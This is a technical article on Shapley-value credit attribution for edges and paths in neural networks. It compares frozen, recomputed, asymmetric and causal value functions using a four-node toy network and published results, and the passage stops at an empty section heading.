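# Graph-aware Shapley values for crediting edges and paths in neural networks

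## Shapley values and networks drawn as graphs

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint outcome among the participants who produced it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. Machine-learning researchers now use it to explain models, treating a model's input features or internal parts as the participants and its output as the outcome. Inside a neural network, the rule bears on how much of the change in output each connection carries when one input replaces another. The original Shapley value does not account for connections, because it treats the participants as an unordered set, whereas the parts of a network form a graph in which earlier parts feed later ones. Several variants of the rule take account of the graph, and they can divide the same change quite differently.

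### The rule and its axioms

Call the participants players, and any set of them a coalition. A value function v gives a number v(S) for every coalition S, namely the outcome when only the players in S are on. Suppose the players come on one at a time, in some order. Each one changes the outcome as it joins, and that change is its marginal contribution in that order. A player's Shapley value is its marginal contribution averaged over all possible orders. For n players,

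φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders and Pᵢ stands for the players that come before i in the order at hand.

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) works through a game with three players whose full coalition is worth 25. Player 1 adds 7 when it joins first or second, but only 2 when it joins last, because the other two players reach 23 without it. It joins last in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is (4 × 7 + 2 × 2)/6, or 32/6. The other players get 50/6 and 68/6, and the three values sum to 25.

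The usual justification for the rule is four axioms, which *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) lists as efficiency, linearity, null player and symmetry. Efficiency means that the credits add up to the difference between the outcome with every player on and the outcome with none on. Linearity means that if an outcome is a weighted sum of two other outcomes, each player's credit is the same weighted sum of its credits for those two. The null player axiom gives zero credit to a player that never changes the outcome, whatever coalition it joins. Symmetry gives equal credit to two players that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them. Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four. According to Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, Shapley's own list had three axioms, one of which covered both efficiency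 and the null player by requiring that whenever the players in some set T determine the outcome by themselves, the credits inside T add up to v(T).

Averaging over every order can credit players that would get no credit if we only removed each one from the full coalition and recorded the loss. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020), which presents a method that assigns credit to connections, gives a simple example. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two inputs is 1, and both inputs go from 0 to 1. Removing either input leaves the output at 1, so both get zero credit for a change they jointly produced. Under the Shapley value, each input contributes 1 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second, so each gets one half.

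### A transformer as a graph

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, turns each token of its input text into a vector, works on these vectors layer by layer, and ends with a score for every token that might come next. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that each head or MLP block adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, from which later components take their input. The input to any component is therefore the sum of the embedded text and the outputs of all earlier components, which makes the network easy to draw as a graph.

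The nodes of the computation graph are the heads and MLP blocks, together with the network's input and its final output. An edge from u to v carries u's output to v's input. Each node's input is a sum of the outputs of all upstream nodes, so every node has an edge to every node downstream of it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The count treats a head as having three separate inputs. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it moves from them. Each earlier component therefore has three edges into each later head, which gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output. Using the same convention, *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) reports 386,713 edges for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is still a small model.

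*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) gives each token position its own copy of the edges, because an edge may raise the output at one position and lower it at another, and the two effects would cancel in a single score for the edge.

A path is a chain of edges from the input to the output. Elhage and colleagues use paths to analyze small attention-only transformers, where the output is exactly a sum with one term per path if the attention patterns are held fixed. MLP blocks are nonlinear, so the output of a full transformer does not split into such a sum, and the effect of one path can depend on what arrives along another. A cut is a set of edges that separates the input from the output, so every path contains at least one edge in the cut.

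Assigning credit also requires a second input for comparison. Researchers who study transformers in this way use a clean input, the one they want to explain, and a corrupted input, which has the same form but calls for a different answer. (*Shapley Flow* calls these the foreground and background.) Hanna and colleagues give the example of "The keys on the cabinet", after which the model should predict "are", and the corrupted input "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The quantity to explain is then a number such as the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". The choice of corrupted input matters because credit can only go to parts that behave differently on the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of a model that deal with the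 landmark. It does not locate parts that respond to the text being English.

Edge ablation tests a single connection. The experimenter runs the network on the clean input but feeds one receiving component the sender's corrupted value, while all other edges work normally. Hanna and colleagues write the general case, with any number of ablated edges, as a formula for the input to a node v:

input to v = Σ [iₑ × zᵤ + (1 − iₑ) × z′ᵤ]

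The sum runs over the edges e into v. The term iₑ is 1 if the edge is intact and 0 if the experimenter has ablated it. The term z′ᵤ is the output of the sending node u on the corrupted input, and zᵤ is u's output in the current run, so an ablation further upstream may already have altered zᵤ.

A circuit is a subgraph of the computation graph said to carry out a particular task. Definitions differ on how small the subgraph has to be. Haklay and colleagues require it to be minimal, while Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest one, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, requires only a set of nodes and edges. The standard test of a circuit is to ablate every edge outside it and measure how closely the network's behaviour matches its original behaviour, a property called faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues measure faithfulness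 on a scale where 0 means the circuit does no better than the whole network on the corrupted input and 1 means it matches the whole network on the clean input.

### A small example

All of this fits in a network with four nodes. The input x feeds A, A feeds B, and both A and B feed the output Y:

A = x,  B = A,  Y = A + B + 2AB

The corrupted input x = 0 gives Y = 0. The clean input x = 1 makes A and B both 1 and gives Y = 4, so there is a change of 4 to divide. The network has four edges (x→A, A→B, A→Y and B→Y) and two paths (x→A→Y and x→A→B→Y). Both paths cross the edge x→A, so that edge is a cut by itself. The pairs {A→B, A→Y} and {A→Y, B→Y} are also cuts.

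When A and B take only the values 0 and 1, the formula for Y, A + B + 2AB, equals (A + B)². The output node therefore depends only on the sum of its inputs, like a component in a transformer. The example leaves out the edges x→B and x→Y, which a transformer would have.

Ablating edges one at a time again fails to divide the change in this network's output correctly. Ablating A→Y leaves the output node with 0 from A and 1 from B, so Y falls from 4 to 1, a loss of 3. Ablating B→Y also lowers Y by 3. The two losses add up to 6, although Y is only 4 and these edges carry everything that reaches it, because the term 2AB disappears in both cases and is counted twice. Single removals therefore give too much credit here, whereas they gave too little in the either-or case above. Wu and Barez make the general point about transformers that the effect of corrupting two edges together need not equal the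 sum of their separate effects.

### Frozen and recomputed value functions

To compute Shapley values for A and B, we need v(S) for each of the four coalitions, but the formula for φ doesn't define v(S). Suppose A is on and B is off. A takes its clean value, 1, but we still have to choose a value for B.

One answer is that B keeps its corrupted value, 0, whatever happens upstream. This is the frozen value function, in which components in the coalition take their clean values and all others keep their corrupted ones. The other answer is that B, being off, computes its output from its current input. A now sends it 1, so B becomes 1. This is the recomputed value function, in which changes propagate downstream. In both versions, the input x stays at 0 and only the components in the coalition are set directly to their clean values.

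| Players on | Frozen: A, B | Frozen: v(S) | Recomputed: A, B | Recomputed: v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 4 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 1 | 4 | 1, 1 | 4 |

Only one row differs, the one in which A is on and B is off.

Researchers use both the frozen and the recomputed versions. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) applies the frozen version inside a single attention head, with the head's query, key and value as the players. Players in the coalition use activations from the clean prompt, the others use activations from the corrupted prompt, and eight evaluations per head cover every coalition. The recomputed version corresponds to ordinary activation patching, which runs the network on the corrupted input and overwrites a chosen component with its clean value. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that such a patch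 normally affects everything downstream of the component. In causal inference, the same idea is written v(S) = E[Y | do(S = s)], the expected outcome when an outside intervention sets the variables in S to the values s. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) uses this value function, and *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same construction for input features that influence one another. The small network is deterministic, so the expectation is not needed there.

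*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) takes an intermediate approach to dividing credit among the filters of an image classifier. A filter outside the coalition outputs its average over a set of images, while one inside runs normally on whatever it receives. Removing the 20 filters with the highest values cut the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74% to 8%, while removing 20 random ones made no difference. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) treats ten attention heads of GPT-2 small in the same way and evaluates all 1,024 coalitions, which took about 21 minutes on one processor. In the four-node network, with the corrupted value in place of the average, this approach changes one entry of the frozen column. With B on and A off, B runs normally, receives 0 and outputs 0, so v({B}) falls from 1 to 0. The Shapley values become 2.5 for A and 1.5 for B.

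### What the ordinary Shapley value leaves out

With the frozen value function as the table has it, two players can join in two orders. If A joins first it adds 1, and B then adds 3. If B joins first it adds 1, and A adds 3. Each averages (1 + 3)/2, so the ordinary Shapley values are

A = 2,  B = 2

The credits add up to 4, as efficiency requires. A and B are interchangeable in the frozen column, so by the symmetry axiom they receive equal credit.

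But A and B are not interchangeable in the network. B was active only because A was. If we hold A at 0 on the clean input and let the rest of the network run, B and the output both fall to 0. The frozen values don't reflect this dependence. If we replace the edge A→B with an edge from x to B, so that B = x, B no longer depends on A, yet every entry in the frozen column stays the same and the Shapley values are still 2 and 2. The recomputed column does change. With A on and B off, B is now computed from x, which is still 0, so v({A}) falls from 4 to 1.

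The frozen calculation also relies on a state that the original network never reaches. Its entry for B alone sets B = 1 and A = 0, but in the network B always equals A. Frye and colleagues make a similar objection about input features, where the standard calculation can combine "never married" with "husband" in one imaginary person.

The equal split correctly describes how the output node combines what reaches it along A→Y and B→Y, where A and B contribute equally. But it doesn't show how much of B's 2 came from A, and an account of what each connection carried has to include the edge A→B.

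Three changes to the calculation can bring that edge back in. One is to restrict the permitted orders, for instance by requiring A to join before B. Another is to replace the frozen value function with the recomputed one. The third is to credit edges or whole paths instead of components, which makes it possible to separate what A sends directly to the output from what it sends through B. Frye and colleagues' asymmetric Shapley values change the orders. Heskes and colleagues change the value function, and they point out that a method can make either change without the other. Shapley Flow credits edges and also restricts the orders.

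## Asymmetric Shapley values and the order in which components join

Frye and colleagues developed asymmetric Shapley values for a model's input features. Their argument against the symmetry axiom starts with redundant features. Suppose one feature completely determines another, as A determines B in the four-node network. If the second also determines the first, the two are equally informative about the output, and the axiom requires an equal split of the credit. Frye and colleagues argue that we might want to give all the credit to the cause and none to its effect. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, raise the same objection for contributors of data or other content. If one contributor copies another, symmetry gives the copier as much credit as the originator.

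Without the symmetry axiom, the orders no longer have to count equally. Each order π gets a weight w(π) of zero or more, and the weights sum to 1. A player's asymmetric Shapley value is the weighted average of its marginal contributions,

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)]

with the sum and Pᵢ as before. Setting every weight to 1/n! gives back the ordinary Shapley value. Efficiency holds whatever the weights are, because the marginal contributions within any single order already add up to the whole change in the outcome. The linearity and null player axioms survive too.

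Game theorists had studied this formula for decades as random-order values. It goes back to a discussion paper by Dubey and Weber (1977), which Weber (1988) developed in *Probabilistic values for games* into an account of what each of Shapley's axioms contributes. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) restates one of Weber's results. If a rule gives each player a weighted average of its marginal contributions, with weights that don't depend on the game, and the credits always add up to the total, then the rule is a random-order value. So anyone who wants to keep both marginal contributions and efficiency can choose only the weights on the orders.

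Frye and colleagues describe their values as the only ones that satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom. This uniqueness result also requires monotonicity, which Lee and colleagues include when they state Weber's theorem. Monotonicity rules out negative credit in games where adding a player never lowers the outcome. Without it, a rule for two players could give one order a weight of 2 and the other a weight of −1, which would satisfy the other three axioms but would not be an average over orders.

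### Causes first or effects first

The axioms don't determine the weights, so we have to choose them using knowledge about the players. Frye and colleagues propose two schemes. Distal weighting permits only orders in which every known cause comes before its effects, and weights them equally. A cause then gets credit for its influence on the output while its effects are still unknown, and each effect gets credit only for what it adds once its causes are known. Proximate weighting permits only orders in which effects come before their known causes. Neither scheme requires a complete causal graph, and with no causal knowledge both reduce to the ordinary Shapley value.

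Distal weighting also has a precursor in game theory. In 1992 Faigle and Kern defined a Shapley value for players under precedence constraints, and *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) uses this value. The constraints rule out some coalitions, so the value function need not be defined for them.

Frye and colleagues first demonstrated their method on census data. They trained a neural network to predict from twelve features whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with 85% accuracy. Four of the features (age, sex, native country and race) are plausible causes of the other eight, which include education, marital status and occupation. They therefore allowed only orders that place all four before the other eight, which is one order in 495. They then averaged each feature's credit over the dataset to get its share of the model's accuracy.

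Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 percentage points of accuracy. That is a lot here, because 76% of the people are in the same income class and a model could reach 76% accuracy by always predicting that class. Sex helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, among other things, and because it joins early, it gets credit for the information it shares with them.

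This result depends as much on the value function as on the order. Frye and colleagues set v(S) to the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. Adding sex to S therefore shifts the expected values of the other features, and sex gets credit for the resulting change in output even if the sex input has little direct effect on the network. The experiment illustrates the method but doesn't test it, because nobody has independently measured how much credit sex should get.

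Frye and colleagues also applied asymmetric Shapley values to seizure detection, using one-second recordings of brain activity with 178 time steps each. They permitted only the chronological order, so each step's credit was the accuracy it added to the steps before it. Ordinary Shapley values were spread across the whole second, whereas the asymmetric values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. As a check, they trained a separate classifier on each initial stretch of the recording, and the classifiers' accuracies closely matched the running totals of the asymmetric values.

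Putting effects before their causes is useful for tasks such as testing for discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated university admissions in which men and women tend to apply to different departments. In one version, gender affected admission only through the choice of department. In the other, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. With department placed before gender, gender's credit was practically zero in the first version and clearly nonzero in the second. Ordinary Shapley values could not distinguish the two cases because they generally give every feature some credit.

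### Both orders in the small network

In the four-node network, A joins before B under distal weighting and after B under proximate weighting. The values of v(S) worked out earlier give the following credits.

| Order | Frozen components | Recomputed components |
|---|---|---|
| A first (distal) | A = 1, B = 3 | A = 4, B = 0 |
| B first (proximate) | A = 3, B = 1 | A = 3, B = 1 |

If B is recomputed, A gets all the credit by joining first, as Frye and colleagues would want for a cause that fully determines its effect. If B is frozen, A gets only a quarter of the total by joining first, and more by joining last. The credit therefore depends on whether B is recomputed or frozen as well as on the order.

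Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) explain this in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*. Two players interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and here the interaction is v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}). The ordinary Shapley value splits it evenly, while in any single order all of it goes to the player that joins last. With frozen components the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, which comes from the term 2AB, so a player gets 2 more by joining last than by joining first. With recomputed components it is 4 − 4 − 1 = −1, because switching on A already brings in B's effect, so a player gets 1 less by joining last.

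Putting A first also removes the impossible state noted earlier, B = 1 with A = 0, from the calculation. The frozen version still uses A = 1 with B = 0, which is also impossible, but the recomputed version does not.

Frye and colleagues' own value function instead relies on what one value reveals about another, and in this network B = 1 reveals that A = 1. If we keep the corrupted run as the baseline, v({A}) and v({B}) are both 4, so whichever component joins first gets all the credit. Observing B is as informative as observing A, so all the information about direction has to come from the order. Heskes and colleagues prove that when causes join before their effects and no hidden common cause links the players, this value function gives the same credits as one based on intervention (the do-operator).

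### The objection from XOR

Heskes and colleagues object that adding a causal link can change the asymmetric values even if the link has no effect. Their example is a model that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. Suppose all four combinations of inputs are equally likely and we want to explain a case where the output is 1. The expected output is 1/2 before we know either input. It stays at 1/2 when we learn one input and rises to 1 when we learn the other, so whichever input joins second gets 1/2. Averaging over both orders gives each input a credit of 1/4.

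Adding a causal link of zero strength from the first input to the second leaves the model and the data unchanged, but distal weighting then permits only one order, and the credits change to (0, 1/2).

Heskes and colleagues also varied the strength of the link, training 100 small networks at each setting. In theory, the gap between the two asymmetric values grows towards 1/2 as the link weakens towards zero, but is 0 when there is no link. The simulations showed the same discontinuity. With their own causal Shapley values, which can keep both orders, the gap closes as the link weakens.

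The four-node network shows the same jump. Let B take its input from x, and let the edge A→B have a weight of zero. If we leave the edge out of the graph, A and B get 2 each. If we include it, A must join first, so A gets 1 and B gets 3 under both the frozen and the recomputed value function. This matters for transformers, whose graphs contain every downstream edge, even those whose signal makes no difference.

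Order also affects credit in less extreme cases than XOR. Kelen and colleagues consider the target (2X₁ + 2X₂)², where X₁ and X₂ are independent and contribute equally. If credit is measured by the share of the target's variance each variable explains, putting X₁ first gives X₂ three times as much credit as X₁. The ratio is the same as in the frozen calculation above, where the output is also the square of a sum. If the target is the product X₁X₂, with the same order, X₂ gets all the credit.

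They also found such interactions in real data. In a dataset on violent crime in American communities, the share of people aged 12 to 29 explained 7.58% of the variance by itself, and the share of men who had never married explained 9.22%. Together they explained 22.70%, even though the two variables are strongly correlated and might be expected to overlap. Whichever came second therefore got credit for much more than it explained alone.

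Kelen and colleagues suggest using models that are sums of functions of single features, which rules out most of these interactions. With such a model, the two variables together explained only 10.83% on the crime data. But this replaces the model, so it doesn't help someone who wants to explain an existing network.

One reply to the objection is that root causes may deserve priority. Heskes and colleagues themselves grant that people tend to credit or blame the root cause when events form a chain in time, and that asymmetric values may then be preferable. They still consider symmetric values much less sensitive to mistakes in the causal model. Frye and colleagues accept that a flexible method depends on the user's causal claims, and advise having an expert verify the claims first.

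The appeal to root causes works when cause and effect carry overlapping information, as in the recomputed network. It doesn't work for the XOR example, where the supposed root cause joins first and gets no credit. Placing causes first gives them more credit only if the interaction is negative.

Another way out is to make the restriction on orders gradual. Lee and colleagues attach a strength to each claim that one player should precede another, and they penalise an order for the claims it violates without forbidding it. When the players otherwise have equal priority, an order's weight is proportional to exp(−βV), where V is the total strength of the violated claims and β sets how heavily violations count. For two players and one claim of strength s, the preferred order gets the weight

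p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βs))

In the XOR example the credits become (1 − p)/2 for the first input and p/2 for the second. When the link has zero strength, p = 1/2 and the credits stay at (1/4, 1/4). As the link gets stronger, they move smoothly towards (0, 1/2). Lee and colleagues designed the method for other purposes, including data with circular preferences, where people prefer language model A to B, B to C and C to A. An earlier method, *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), gives individual players different weights but still forbids every order that violates a constraint, so it would not remove the jump.

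The gradual version still requires choosing β and the strengths. Lee and colleagues think there is no correct setting, and they recommend reporting how the credits change across a range of settings. The method also doesn't change where the credit for an interaction goes. In the XOR example, the first input still gets almost no credit when the link is strong.

### Genes and tumour stage

Restricting the order is easier to justify when the order comes from well-established knowledge. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) models relapse-free survival in 845 patients with colorectal cancer, using gene data, tumour stage, age, gender and the side of the tumour. It places the genes before the stage because genetic changes are often close to the root cause of a disease and can affect survival through the stage of the tumour. The other features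 can join at any point.

They measured performance with the C-index, the proportion of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5, and the full model scored 0.754. When they removed the genes and refitted the model, the score fell only to 0.731, which suggests that the genes hardly matter. Shapley values instead split up the full model's entire 0.254 improvement over guessing.

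| Feature | Ordinary Shapley value | Asymmetric, genes before stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Gender | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Tumour side | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The asymmetric values attribute more than two thirds of the improvement to the genes. Much of the difference between the columns comes from information that genes and stage share, and there is a biological reason to assign that information to the genes. Measuring the genes' role by removing them understates it, because the stage still supplies the shared information.

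van de Wiel and colleagues nevertheless warn against reading the values as causal effects without further assumptions. Their calculation, like that of Frye and colleagues, is based on what features reveal about one another, and it doesn't estimate what would happen if someone altered a patient's genes. They preferred it to causal Shapley values because the latter require knowing whether the remaining correlations come from hidden common causes or from mutual influence, which clinical researchers often don't know.

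### Computing the values

Restricting the orders can make Shapley values much faster to compute. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) shows this for features that follow a Naive Bayes distribution, in which one root feature influences all the others and these are independent once the root is known. For these features, computing ordinary Shapley values is #P-hard even for a model that depends on a single feature, which rules out an efficient exact algorithm under standard assumptions. The paper proves that asymmetric values using the Naive Bayes graph as the causal graph can be computed efficiently for a class of models exactly when ordinary Shapley values can be computed efficiently for that class with independent features.

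The proof relies on the root always joining first. The root's credit is therefore v({root}) − v(∅), the difference between two average outputs. Once the root's value is fixed, the remaining features are independent and can join in any order, so their asymmetric values are ordinary Shapley values for independent features. For the converse, suppose all the features are independent. We can treat each feature in turn as a root with no influence on the rest, compute the asymmetric values, and average the results. Each feature comes first equally often, so the average is the ordinary Shapley value.

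The theorem makes the calculation practical for decision trees but not for neural networks in general, because ordinary Shapley values are already intractable for them when the features are independent. That intractability result concerns averages over a distribution of inputs. With one clean and one corrupted input, computing v(S) takes a single run of the network, and the calculation is long mainly because there are so many coalitions.

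Companeetz and colleagues reduce that number by grouping orders. The marginal contribution of a player x depends only on which players came before it, not on how they were arranged. Orders with the same set of players before x therefore form an equivalence class, which needs only one calculation. If x is one of a root's eleven children, there are 11! = 39,916,800 permitted orders, but only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classes, because each of the other ten children is either before x or after it.

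van de Wiel and colleagues use the same idea. In the simplest version of their problem, genes G must precede disease stage D, and a further feature C can join at any time. The permitted orders are GDC, GCD and CGD. D follows G alone in one order and follows both G and C in two, so its marginal contributions to {G} and {G, C} get weights of 1/3 and 2/3.

The reduction in computation can be large in practice. Kelen and colleagues analyzed a mobile-phone network whose causal graph permitted 1,134 orders but only 62 distinct coalitions. In *shapr*, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) illustrate their software with a seven-feature model of bicycle rentals, in which only 20 of the 128 coalitions respect the causal order.

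For a rooted tree, Companeetz and colleagues can list the classes without going through the orders. The ancestors of x always come before it and its descendants always come after, so only the unrelated branches can vary. Let f(y) be the number of ways in which the branch starting at y can be divided between "before x" and "after x". If y is a leaf, f(y) = 2. Otherwise

f(y) = 1 + the product of f(z) over the children z of y

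The 1 covers the case where y comes after x, which means the whole branch must also come after x. If y comes before x, the branches below y can be divided independently. Multiplying f over all the unrelated branches gives the number of classes, which is at most hˡ + 1 for a tree with depth h and l leaves. Another algorithm counts the orders in each class, in time polynomial in the number of classes. Since the counts depend only on the graph, they can be reused for every input and every model.

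They tested this on Child, a standard medical network, after removing some edges to eliminate loops. The reduced network has 7.41 × 10¹¹ permitted orders but an average of about 2,003 classes per feature, and finding all the classes took less than a second.

For other directed graphs without cycles, Companeetz and colleagues estimate the values from a random sample of topological orders. One way to draw an order is to choose its nodes from first to last, each with a probability proportional to the number of permitted orders that continue with it. Counting those orders is intractable in general, but it is feasible if each node has few neighbours and the graph has no loops even when we ignore edge directions. For arbitrary graphs, they use an existing random-walk method that samples orders almost uniformly.

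Generating 1,000 sampled orders on Child took about 1.1 seconds, and the resulting estimates had an average relative error of around 8%, with the largest percentage errors on values close to zero. The experiments used decision trees, for which v(S) is quick to compute. In a large neural network, evaluating each new coalition requires another run of the network, and a densely connected graph lacks both the tree structure that the exact algorithm needs and the loop-free structure that makes orders easy to count.

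## Causal Shapley values and effects that run downstream

Heskes and colleagues keep every order and change the value function. Their causal Shapley values use

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where f is the model, X stands for its features and x is the input to explain. The do-operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference and stands for the kind of outside intervention that the recomputed value function makes on components. It cuts the features in S off from their usual causes, and the remaining features respond in whatever way they normally respond to theirs.

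### Setting a value and observing it

Two older value functions treat the features outside S differently. The marginal version draws them from their ordinary distribution, regardless of the values of the features in S. The conditional version, which Frye and colleagues use, draws them from the cases in which the features in S have the values x_S. Intervening on a feature changes the expected values of its effects but not of its causes.

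*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives a small example in which X influences M, M influences Y, and a model predicts M by averaging X and Y. X and Y are both 1 in the case being explained, and each averages 0.5 overall. Observing that Y = 1 raises the expected value of X to 0.778, since Y tends to be high when X is, so the conditional v({Y}) is (0.778 + 1)/2 = 0.889. Forcing Y to be 1 leaves the expected value of X at 0.5, so the causal v({Y}) is 0.75. The credit to Y falls from about 0.19 to 0.125.

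In the four-node network, with the corrupted run as the baseline, all three versions give v = 0 with neither component on and v = 4 with both on. They differ when only one is on.

| Value function | v({A}) | v({B}) | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Causal | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The marginal row is the same as the frozen calculation, because with a single corrupted input the "ordinary distribution" of B is just the value 0. The conditional row gives the same equal split because knowing either A or B determines the other. Only the causal row reflects that A drives B and not the reverse.

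### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes and colleagues split each marginal contribution in two. Suppose player i joins after the players in P. Let m be the expected output if the model receives the new value xᵢ but the other players outside P behave as if nobody had set i. Then

direct effect = m − v(P)
indirect effect = v(P ∪ {i}) − m

The two add up to the marginal contribution, so averaging each of them over the orders splits the Shapley value as well. Marginal values have no indirect part, because under the marginal value function nothing responds to i. (Causal mediation analysis has a similar split into natural direct and indirect effects.)

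For A in the small network, m is the output when the output node receives A = 1 and B hasn't yet reacted. If A joins first, m = 1, so the direct effect is 1 − 0 = 1. Letting B react then raises the output from 1 to 4, so the indirect effect is 3. If B joins first, it is already fixed at 1 when A joins, so A's whole contribution of 3 is direct.

| Order | A, direct | A, indirect | B, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
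| A first | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| B first | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A's direct credit equals its frozen value of 2. The frozen calculation also assigned 2 to B for what reaches the output along B→Y. Causal Shapley values split that credit into 1.5 for A, as an indirect effect, and 0.5 for B.

The split is uneven because of the term 2AB. Without it, the output would be A + B, and A and B would each get half of the 1 that arrives through B. The 2AB term adds 2 to the output, and A gets all of it in both orders. If A joins first, B follows automatically and the 2 counts as part of A's indirect effect. If B joins first, the 2 appears only once A joins, so it counts as part of A's direct effect. A's total is therefore 1 from its own term, 0.5 from B's term, and 2 from the product.

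Whether B should get any credit is debatable, since it only copies A. Its 0.5 comes entirely from the order in which B joins first, which requires B = 1 while A = 0. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to this step in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. They argue that if a feature's value in the input may have depended on its parent's value, forcing the feature's value without also forcing the parent's is not a coherent intervention.

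The objection is weaker inside a network, because activation patching carries out exactly this intervention. But the result shows what B could do if something other than A switched it on, and when the clean input replaces the corrupted one, only A switches it on. That is a good reason to prefer the asymmetric answer for recomputed components, 4 for A and 0 for B, when explaining where the change of 4 came from.

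However, keeping both orders avoids the jump behind the XOR objection. In the earlier variant of the network, where the edge A→B has zero weight, the causal values are 2 and 2 whether or not we draw the edge.

The indirect part is a single number, however many routes it covers. If A fed two later components instead of one, A's indirect credit would not show how much of the effect went through each.

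### Four causal structures

Heskes and colleagues compare the different Shapley values using a model with two features that ignores the first one, f(x₁, x₂) = βx₂. Both features average zero, and the expected value of X₂ given x₁ is αx₁. Four different causal structures can produce this same pattern in the data:

- In the chain, X₁ causes X₂. For example, the season affects the temperature, and the model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature.
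- In the fork, X₂ causes X₁. X₂ is now the season and X₁ the temperature, and the model predicts hotel occupancy from the season.
- In the confounder, a hidden third variable causes both. X₁ is obesity, X₂ is sleep apnoea, the model predicts hours of sleep, and a genetic predisposition lies behind both conditions.
- In the cycle, obesity and sleep apnoea each make the other worse.

Only v({X₁}) depends on the method and the structure. The expected output is 0 when no features are set, and the output is βx₂ once X₂ is set, whatever X₁ is. The marginal version gives v({X₁}) = 0 in all four structures. The conditional version gives αβx₁ in all four, because x₁ is always informative about X₂. The causal version gives αβx₁ in the chain and the cycle, where changing X₁ changes X₂, and 0 in the fork and the confounder, where it doesn't.

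Three patterns of credit are possible. The last column of the table uses α = 0.5, β = 1, x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 5, so the output is 5.

| Pattern | Credit to X₁ (all indirect) | Credit to X₂ (all direct) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 0 | βx₂ | 0 and 5 |
| Evenly split | ½αβx₁ | βx₂ − ½αβx₁ | 1 and 4 |
| Root cause | αβx₁ | βx₂ − αβx₁ | 2 and 3 |

Bucur (2025), in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, a set of slides by one of Heskes's co-authors, lists which pattern each method produces.

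| Shapley value | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | direct only | direct only | direct only | direct only |
| Conditional, all orders | evenly split | evenly split | evenly split | evenly split |
| Conditional, causes first | root cause | direct only | evenly split | evenly split |
| Causal, all orders | evenly split | direct only | direct only | evenly split |
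| Causal, causes first | root cause | direct only | direct only | evenly split |

Neither marginal values nor ordinary conditional values change across the columns, so neither depends on the causal structure. Putting causes first improves the conditional values for the chain and the fork but not for the confounder. With the confounder, these values still credit obesity for part of the predicted hours of sleep, although changing a person's weight would not change their sleep apnoea and so would not change the prediction.

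The small network is a chain with an extra edge from A to the output. Replacing A→B with x→B turns it into the confounder case, where x is the common cause.

Heskes and colleagues use norm theory to argue that the causal versions give better explanations. The theory holds that people explain an event by contrasting it with a more normal alternative. They trained a model on daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and picked two days in 2012 with temperatures of about 13°C, one in October and one in December. The model predicted just over 6,000 rentals for each. That temperature is cool for October and mild for December, but marginal values explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, giving temperature almost all the credit. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season. Causal values computed over all orders credited both temperature and season, and gave different explanations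 for the two days. The example makes the case intuitively, but nobody asked people which explanation they found better, and Heskes and colleagues call for user studies.

### Explaining the model or the world

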